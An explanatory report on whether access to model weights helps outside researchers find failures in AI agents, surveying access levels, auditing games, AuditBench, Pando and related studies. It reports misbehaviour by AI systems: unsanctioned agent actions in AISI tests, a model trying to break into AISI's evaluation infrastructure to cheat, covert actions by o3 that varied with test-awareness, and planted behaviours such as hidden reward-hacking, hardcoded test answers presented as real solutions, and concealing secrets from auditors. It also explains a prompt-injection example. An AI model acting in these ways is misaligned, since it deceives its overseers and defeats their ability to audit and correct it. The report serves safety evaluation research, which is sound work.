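# Does access to model weights help outside researchers find failures in AI agents?

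## Model weights, AI agents and levels of access

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools and act over many steps instead of answering once. Companies use agents to write code, maintain servers and look for security holes, and the agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for or permitted. Developers test their own agents for such failures. Government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and academics also test these agents, but they usually don't have the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model outputs for a given input. These outside researchers mostly send the model text and read what comes back. Experiments can measure, at least in part, how many failures they miss as a result.

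### One tool call from the inside

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server, and it has one tool for listing files, one for asking the user a question, and one for deleting files. The model takes the text so far (the task, the descriptions of the tools, and any earlier steps), converts it into long lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the incoming numbers into new ones, called activations. The activations depend on the text the model is processing, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

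At the end of the stack the model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To keep things simple, let each tool's name be a single token, and let the scores be 2 for "list", 1 for "ask" and −1 for "delete", with everything else negligible. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

P(option) = e^(its score) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all options)

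That gives roughly 70.5% for listing, 26% for asking and 3.5% for deleting. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. This is why the same agent with the same task may list files in one run and delete them in another.

A gradient is a set of slopes, one for each number used to compute the score for "delete". Each slope shows how much the score would change if that number rose slightly. Developers train models by taking gradients with respect to the weights. An investigator can instead take them with respect to the input, to see which parts of the text raise the score for "delete" and look for wording that raises it further. Somebody has to run that calculation on the weights, because the gradients can't be calculated from the model's answers alone.

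The example also shows one thing that a person who sees only outputs loses. Twenty runs would miss the 3.5% option about half the time, whereas anyone who can see the probabilities reads it off at once. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make this point in general form: with logits or log-probabilities, evaluators can estimate how a model tends to perform directly instead of relying on repeated sampling. (A provider can show these figures without handing over any weights. And a real agent makes hundreds of such draws, each depending on the last, so the odds of one step are a long way from the odds of a whole course of action.)

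### The agent around the model

So far the model has produced only text. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, reads the text, recognises a call to the listing tool, checks that the agent has permission and runs the tool. The tool is a small program that reads the server's disk. The disk is part of the environment, which consists of the files, networks, websites, people and other agents that the agent can affect. When the tool returns its list, the scaffold adds it to the text, perhaps after shortening it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the scaffold stops it. The record of messages, tool calls and results is called the transcript. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. The provider may show this chain of thought in full, summarise it or withhold it.

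Only one part of this machinery is in the weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the system built with it, and note that one model can underpin many systems with different risks. They list access to the environment and scaffolding separately from access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues likewise classify system prompts, tools, permissions and scaffolds as deployment information, and point out that scaffolding can change performance considerably while the model stays the same. A researcher with the weights behind the server agent would not learn from them that the scaffold cuts off every file list after a hundred entries.

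### What counts as a failure

This report uses "agent failure" to mean a harmful, unauthorised or deceptive course of action by an agent, whatever part of the system caused it. The definition is broad because investigators usually know the bad outcome before they know its cause.

Sometimes the model takes a harmful action without anyone tricking it. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late July 2026. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

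In other cases an attacker causes the failure. In prompt injection, the attacker places hostile text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. A log file on the server might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to email the password file to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the log's contents in one stream of text and has to tell them apart. The attack works only if the model complies and the scaffold lets the email out. Attackers can also target the software directly. According to OpenAI, quoted in CyberScoop, work with the US standards agency NIST uncovered two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems an agent could reach in a session and impersonate the agent's user on websites.

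The remaining kind of failure is malfunction, where something breaks. For example, the scaffold may cut off the part of the file list that shows a folder is in use, and the agent then deletes the folder.

A failure can come from both the test environment and the model. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its cyber tests, leaving it with no solution. The model under test tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside service on the open internet, in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Access to the weights might help someone understand the model's persistence, but it could not have revealed the misconfiguration.

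### Levels of access

Most of the terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, investigators can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations or the sampling probabilities. White-box access gives investigators full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets them fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its weights change. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box access" for a level just short of this, in which investigators can run any procedure on the model indirectly, for example through an interface, but cannot copy the weights.

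Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and deployed the system, such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. It is independent of access to the model's internals, so someone can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

Casper and colleagues also sort techniques by the access they require:

| Technique | Least access that allows it |
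|---|---|
| Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by sampling probabilities | Grey-box |
| Attacks using gradients, attacks on activations, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning | De facto white-box |
| Copying the weights | White-box |
| Review of training data, methods and source code | Outside-the-box |

Under this scheme, copying is the only thing that strictly requires an investigator to have the weights. A developer could offer everything else through a flexible enough interface, though Casper and colleagues consider it an open research problem to design one that is both flexible and secure.

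Later papers draw the boundaries differently. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on custom data in the grey box and the raw chain of thought in the black box, while Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought one level higher. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), count custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore learn much more from the list of what a study's investigators had access to than from the study's label.

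### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues base their argument on the fact that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, by producing it, but cannot prove that none exists. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Almost any set of guesses will miss a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much either, because language models' explanations tend not to match the process that produced the answer.

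Access to the internals is supposed to help in several ways. Gradients let researchers direct their search for failures instead of searching blindly. Some failures may be easier to provoke by changing activations than by changing text, since the model represents concepts more abstractly there. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Studying the internals can also supply evidence that a failure is absent, which queries can't. Casper and colleagues use the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries can only turn up cases in which it doesn't, but with activations the auditor can test whether a classifier can identify the user's politics from the model's internal state. If it can't, they argue, the model lacks the information it would need to pander. This argument depends on the classifier being good enough.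 A capable model will also presumably represent the user's politics whether or not it panders, and in that likelier case the test can't show whether it does.

They concede that the case for access to weights is weaker for language models. Text comes in discrete units, so the gradient methods that work well on images are harder to apply. Some black-box methods are competitive, and prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient method on an open-source model and transferring the result, which required only weights that anyone could download.

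*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* surveys techniques but does not compare what auditors find in the same model with and without access to its weights. Much of its evidence for the power of gradients comes from image models, and the attacks on agents it cites target reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models with tools. The paper is best read as making the founding claim of this literature, which later researchers set out to test. Some did so in auditing games, where investigators look for a behaviour that others have deliberately trained into a model.

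*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum any audit needs because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This matters for agents because their failures are actions, such as deleting a folder, and a suspicious pattern in the activations does not by itself show that the agent has taken one.

The newest argument for deeper access concerns models that can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well for evaluators and differently afterwards. Its main evidence that access to internals helps is Anthropic's work on its own model, Mythos Preview. Signs that the model took the situation for a test appeared in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8% and in its activations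 at a rate of 6.5%. The gap is large, but Anthropic's staff measured it with all of a developer's resources, and suspecting a test is not itself a failure.

### Uplift, and four jobs that weights might help with

To compare forms of access, one needs a quantity. For a failure that is really there, let

uplift = P(found with weights) − P(found without weights), at equal budget

If seven in ten teams find a failure with access to the weights and five in ten find it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Budget means staff time, computing power and any other information the teams have.

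Because the comparison is made at equal budget, the uplift can be negative. Hours spent training classifiers on activations are not available for reading transcripts. With unlimited time, the uplift could never fall below zero, because a person with the weights can still do everything that a person without them can. Outside evaluators have had little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release got about one week, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

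The choice of baseline matters about as much. Access to weights will look very useful compared with a filtered chat window, but probably less so compared with access to raw chains of thought, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the developer's logs. A study also needs to count false alarms separately, because an investigator who flags everything will catch every real failure.

Finding a failure can mean at least four things. Suppose the server agent has deleted a customer's backups. Noticing the failure means seeing that the deletion happened. Identifying the pattern means working out when it happens, perhaps whenever the disk is nearly full and no human has replied for an hour. Confirming the pattern means showing that those conditions cause the deletion, by changing them and seeing the behaviour change. Explaining it means saying what in the model, or around it, makes those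 conditions matter. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents afterwards, and any of the four tasks can come up at any of these stages.

There is no reason to expect weights to help equally with every step in finding a failure. Noticing a failure often requires only that somebody watch the agent work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company then suspended access.

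An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model is a useful example of how researchers can confirm a suspected cause. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and let it continue. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't let investigators rewrite the model's reasoning, but doing so doesn't require access to weights or activations, and a provider could offer it as a feature. Apollo Research nonetheless cites the experiment in support of white-box access, which is a good reason to check which part of the access any such result depended on.

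### Who holds which access now

For the strongest models, outsiders mostly work through an interface that the developer controls. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), the deepest technical access OpenAI had given any of its listed external evaluators was the ability to query versions of the model without safety training, with the safety filters off. The nonprofit evaluator METR got somewhat more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists access through an interface to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire. The list does not include weights or activations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

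Since then, outside researchers have mainly gained access to companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's terms as much more restrictive than the company had promised.

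Outsiders who want weights turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models trail closed ones, though how far depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months on general capability since January 2026, and six to seven months on cyber tasks. The general lag amounts to 8 points on the index Epoch AI uses, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI put the cyber lag of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Benchmarks with public questions may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on these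 benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

Open models are only about a few months behind the best closed models, but even that short gap could matter for research on agents, because some failures may only appear once a model is strong enough to keep working for a long time. OpenAI attributed what it saw in its long-running model to persistence, which lets such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Full access to a model that gives up after an hour may not help a researcher find these failures, because the model may not have them.

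## Reading a model's internals to find planted behaviour

An experiment can measure uplift only if someone already knows what there is to find. In an auditing game, the researchers know because they planted the failure themselves, usually by fine-tuning an open-weight model to misbehave in one specific way. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. Almost all measurements of how much reading internals helps investigators come from model organisms, and nearly all of these are chat models without tools.

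### How the reading tools work

The activations at a single token of a large model are a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. The simplest way to turn them into words is the logit lens. In the server example, the model scored "list", "ask" and "delete" after its last layer. The logit lens applies that scoring step to activations from an earlier layer and returns the tokens with the highest scores. If "delete" ranks high in the middle layers and then drops away, the investigator has found an option that never reached the output. The method needs no training and very little computing power, but it returns only single tokens, and the middle layers may hold information in a form that the scoring step can't decode.

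A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or criticism of a government. Researchers (or, more often now, a language model) label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Some features are active on almost everything, and an investigator has to filter them out. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) does this by multiplying a feature's average activation by log(1/d), where d is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A feature active on one token in ten gets a multiplier of 2.3, and one active on one token in ten thousand gets 9.2.

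With an activation oracle, the investigator can put questions in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations from the original. The question contains blank placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

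new h = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would. It was trained on about a million exercises, such as answering questions about a system prompt from the activations alone, or guessing the words just before or after the place an activation came from. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training took 90 hours of high-end chip time, which an outside group with the weights can afford.

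An oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs often guessed wrong without expressing doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details, vagueness and a subtler fault called text inversion among the common problems. In text inversion, the oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, in which case the investigator could have read the transcript instead. Repeated sampling helps with invented details. On a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight samples in ten agreed, 94.3% were right, but they had answers for only 19.4% of the items.

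Gradient attribution uses gradients with respect to the input, as in the server example, but usually takes them on the difference between two scores, such as those for "delete" and "ask". Each phrase gets a total, which is the sum of the slopes for its tokens. If the line reporting a full disk has the largest total, it is the most likely cause of the model's choice. A refinement called relevance patching changes the rules for carrying the calculation back through the layers.

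Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and computed the difference between their activations at a middle layer. They then averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five tokens. Because the texts share no subject, whatever remains after averaging reflects the fine-tuning. They read this average difference with a method related to the logit lens. They also steered the model by adding an amplified copy of the difference to its activations as it wrote. One of their test models had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

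### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first auditing game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to hide this when questioned. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the hidden objective. Those three had the weights and could search the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attacks through ordinary prompts.

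The game is good evidence for white-box and outside-the-box access together. It can't show what the weights contributed, because no team had the weights without the data. The data also gave a lot away, since Marks and colleagues had planted the behaviour partly through documents that described it. A team that found those documents was most of the way to the answer. Outsiders who download an open-weight model rarely get its training data, so their position is one that the game did not test. (A later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), had only one team of investigators and couldn't estimate detection rates either.)

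### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues compared techniques one at a time, without access to training data. They built models with three kinds of secret. One model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, another follows an instruction encoded in the prompt, and a third answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A small language model acted as the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and it had to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one technique. For the gender model, it had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

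The best technique was prefilling, which does not use the model's internals. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, on the theory that training to keep a secret applies mainly to the assistant's role. Both had a success rate above 90% on the hidden instruction and on the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also beat the baseline on those two, but by less. Almost no technique worked when the auditor asked directly for the secret word.

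Cywiński and colleagues have a convincing explanation for why internals did worse. A model can refuse to reveal its secret without retrieving it, so when an auditor asks for the secret and the model declines, the secret may be absent from the activations in most runs, and then no reading tool can find it. Readings from the internals did help in most settings on ordinary requests, where the model has to use its secret to reply. The same readings from the unmodified model gave no benefit, except on the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode.

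Better tools narrowed the gap between methods that use a model's internals and black-box methods. On a set of secret-word models, Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle scored 21%, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On the hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

### AuditBench

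With human teams, a researcher can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards everyone knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead and repeated the game thousands of times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some of these are easy to see, like constant flattery. Others appear only in narrow settings, like favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or answering an impossible coding problem with code that returns the expected test answers and presenting it as a real solution.

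The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, while KTO also trains it away from examples of confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two methods of training against confession.

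The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target, usually had one extra tool, and could write up to 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations and ran each one 16 times per model, so every overall percentage below is based on 896 runs.

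| Added to plain chat | Access needed beyond ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches written by a helper model | Raw text input | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, in batches | Control over whose turn it is | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | Control over how the answer starts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
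| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | None | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Ability to change activations | 22.3% |

The five tools that use internals were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two forms of steering. Their value depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target. On models trained on documents and then given supervised training against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering lowers that average, and the other four tools average about 51%, calculated from the published figures. On models trained on demonstrations and then given the same supervised training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the tougher KTO training, they lowered success by 3.5 points for the document models and 3.8 for the demonstration models.

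Models trained with KTO on top of demonstrations were the hardest targets. On these targets, nine of the twelve added tools made the investigator less successful than plain chat did, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 points. The best black-box tools led mostly because of their results on the document models, which were trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour and so readily generate similar ones. Batched text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on those models.

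A reading tool worked as intended on one of the Anti-AI-Regulation models, which express scepticism about AI rules only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With plain chat, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 run of 16, because it had no reason to bring up legislation. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 of 16. The autoencoder listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, although the prompts were unrelated to these topics. The investigator then questioned the target about policy and found that the target's objections to regulation were specific to AI. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, but batched prefilling and batched text completion each reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

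The Contextual Optimism models give only positive feedback to people who mention that they are Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that use internals helped the investigator find this behaviour. Having the target model write the user's messages helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the users it wrote kept introducing themselves as Anthropic staff.

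### Why useful output often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. The output often did, but the investigator still failed. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer several reasons for it.

One problem is that the investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's answer with words the target would have chosen anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

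Tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty tend to admit to faults they don't have, and the investigator followed up these false confessions instead of continuing with questions that would have worked. On the document models with supervised training, it scored 11 points lower with honesty steering than with plain chat, a negative uplift of the kind the equal-budget definition allows for.

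The investigator sometimes failed even after reading good evidence. On the models that hardcode test answers, the autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew about the hardcoding would call that a strong clue, but coming up with a hypothesis from a clue is much harder than recognising that the clue fits one. The investigator, which did not know about the hardcoding, asked some generic coding questions and moved on.

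The comparison in AuditBench was not quite even, though. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools each returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts, while the batched black-box tools could take a hint from the investigator and run up to 100 new prompts in response. Without the helper model, the black-box tools did no better than chat. A tool for reading internals might have done better if the investigator could have chosen the text to examine. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model even when the study came out, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to need less help with their tools.

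### What hosted services allow

Sheshadri and colleagues classify their three best tools as black-box because the tools use only text inputs and outputs, but a customer of a hosted model may still not be able to use them.

A chat model works on one continuous text, in which special markers show where each speaker's turn starts. A hosted chat service normally inserts these markers itself. The customer supplies instructions and user messages and gets back the assistant's turn. Prefilling requires the customer to write the start of the assistant's turn. Sampling the user's turn requires someone to insert the marker for a user message and let the model write the message. Raw text completion requires leaving the markers out.

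Sheshadri and colleagues designed their plain-chat configuration to resemble what most commercial interfaces offer, and it includes none of these three techniques. Cywiński and colleagues call sampling from a half-written user turn a non-standard form of access. Some services have permitted prefilling on some models, so a researcher has to check whether a particular service and model allow it. A provider could offer all three techniques without releasing weights. But a researcher who has the weights runs the software that assembles the text, and so can use all three without asking for permission.

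The largest gain in AuditBench, from 35.5% to 58.0%, came from a method that doesn't involve looking at the model's internals but that many people could not use without the weights. Anyone with the weights could use it. Some of the 22.5-point gain probably came from the helper model, however. None of the 13 configurations had a helper model write batches of ordinary chat messages, so it is unknown how much of the gap that would have closed. The closest was Petri, which did worse than plain chat, but its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and were a poor match for these behaviours.

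### Pando and the elicitation confounder

If investigators do better with a tool for reading a model's internals than without it, the tool may have supplied information that only the internals contain. Or the investigators without it may have questioned the model badly, and could have got the same information by asking better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls how much a model reveals about itself when asked.

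Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case has ten named fields, and the rule uses between one and four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields include whether logging is on and how closely the model is supervised. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason. Another third learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields, and the rest had no training in giving reasons. An investigator saw a model's decisions on ten cases, sometimes along with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on new cases.

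Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of questions and answers the investigator already has, and V is the model's own explanation. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is how much information W adds about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the model's explanation already reveals its decision, that amount is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 units of information. A tool that adds 0.02 units, about 3% of that, could raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, since √(½ × 0.02) = 0.1.

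The bound applies to an ideal investigator, who can ignore a useless tool and so never does worse for having one. Haiku 4.5, however, did worse with a tool in AuditBench. Under the formula, a tool's value also depends on how much the investigator has already learned by other means, so the same tool can help a lot in one study and not at all in another.

Average accuracy came out as follows:

| What the investigator had | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
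|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation, by prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked best. When the explanations were missing or false, the two gradient methods beat every other method the language-model investigators used, scoring roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the baseline of seeing only the ten decisions. The gradient methods also beat that baseline when explanations were truthful, so gradients carry information in that case too, but they aren't worth the trouble when the investigator can learn the rule by asking.

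The accuracy gain of a few points understates what the investigators learned, because to predict decisions they had to recover exact thresholds as well as the right fields. On a separate score for naming the right fields, relevance patching led by 16.8 points when there was no trained explanation. With three example decisions instead of ten, its lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points when the explanation was either missing or false.

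To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from which field they examined, and how much from whether that field mattered to the decision. With relevance patching, whether the field mattered accounted for more than half of the variation. With the logit lens, it accounted for about 2%, while the field's identity accounted for 47%. A logit lens reading therefore mostly shows that the model represents the logging field, and shows very little about whether the field affects what the model does.

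Everything in an agent's transcript will leave some mark on its activations, including hundreds of things that had no influence on what it did next. Finding such a mark is therefore not enough to explain a failure.

### Traces that the planting leaves behind

The most dramatic result in favour of internals comes from comparing them before and after fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues gave readings from this comparison to an investigator built on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 model organisms. With five queries per model, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An investigator without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 queries. The success rates for detailed descriptions were 30% with the readings and 1% without.

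Minder and colleagues regard this as a warning. Their test models had trained on a large amount of text about one subject, and the readings pick up a kind of overfitting, in which the model leans towards that subject whatever the prompt. The trace faded when they mixed in unrelated text, and with as much unrelated text as planted text, their investigator could no longer reliably name even the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace. Similarly, in an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word model without mixing in ordinary conversations, and reading its internals looked unrealistically effective.

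Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more systematically. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military context, and tuned the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often with every method. The models still varied widely in how easily the researchers could read the quirk from their internals. No training method consistently produced the most readable models, but the most realistic one, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced the least readable. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were even harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reach a similar conclusion about two public collections of model organisms and a new set with biases in clinical reasoning.

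These findings weaken the positive results more than the negative ones. If planting a behaviour makes it unusually easy to read, a tool that succeeds on a model organism may still miss a real fault of the same kind, but a tool that fails on the model organism will probably miss the real fault too.

Researchers can also compare two models without access to the internals of either. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts and looked for systematic differences. In one version, a language model described the differences. In the other, a separate open-weight model processed the answers, and a sparse autoencoder trained on that model's activations picked out features that were more common in one set. The two versions performed about equally well. The autoencoder never had access to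 the activations of the models being compared, so the result doesn't show that simple methods match autoencoders that do. An outsider could run either version on a closed model.

Both versions found that one fine-tuned model gave risky financial advice. Both missed another model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman, which rarely showed in the answers because few of the prompts were likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues think access to internals might have revealed it. That is a fair argument for access to weights, but Cywiński and colleagues exposed a very similar assumption by prefilling. However, their auditor already knew to ask about gender, and an investigator in the field would not.

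### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools for reading a model's internals on unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator look for such behaviour. For each case, the investigator made 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

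In one example, Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", misled the model because the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

Such experiments produce questions with known answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues showed a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Opus answered either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool for reading the model's internals. The researchers tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (networks that describe an activation in free text). None of the three improved Opus's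 predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

This result is very different from those of the auditing games. A planted secret stands out because it is unrelated to the rest of the conversation. If "gold" keeps turning up in the activations of a model that is discussing the weather, the investigator has probably found the secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output included things like the parameter names and the mistaken range, but anyone could see both in the transcript. The investigator needed the link between them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues checked the free-text descriptions for edits that did change the behaviour, and only 0.6% of the cases had a description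 that included such a link.

The August study is a limited test of whether access to weights helps. All three of its tools read activations. It did not try gradients, which gave Pando its best results, and it ruled out changing the activations because that comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Researchers with access to a model also don't need to predict what an edit will do, since they can make the edit and look. Reading tools ought to be most valuable where no edit to the prompt can settle the question, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. The August study can't measure their value there directly, although their failure on easier questions is a bad sign.

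It did show that prompt editing, which requires no weights, is a strong alternative. A complete investigation by this method cost about one or two dollars and confirmed causes by experiment.

### From chat models to agents

None of these studies had investigators examine a working agent to find out why it had done something harmful. The August study came closest, because about 9% of its standard prompts were taken from agent transcripts. AuditBench includes some behaviours that would matter in a coding agent, such as hardcoding test answers, but its target models only hold conversations.

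The auditing games also differ from many agent failures because their investigators don't know what is wrong and the model has been trained to hide it. When an agent fails, the transcript will often show the deleted files or the unauthorised login, and the difficulty is explaining when the failure happens and why. The August study is a closer guide to that problem, even though it mostly examines chat responses. It favours editing the transcript and rerunning the model over reading activations. Rerunning is harder with an agent, because the files and websites it was using have to be put back as they were.

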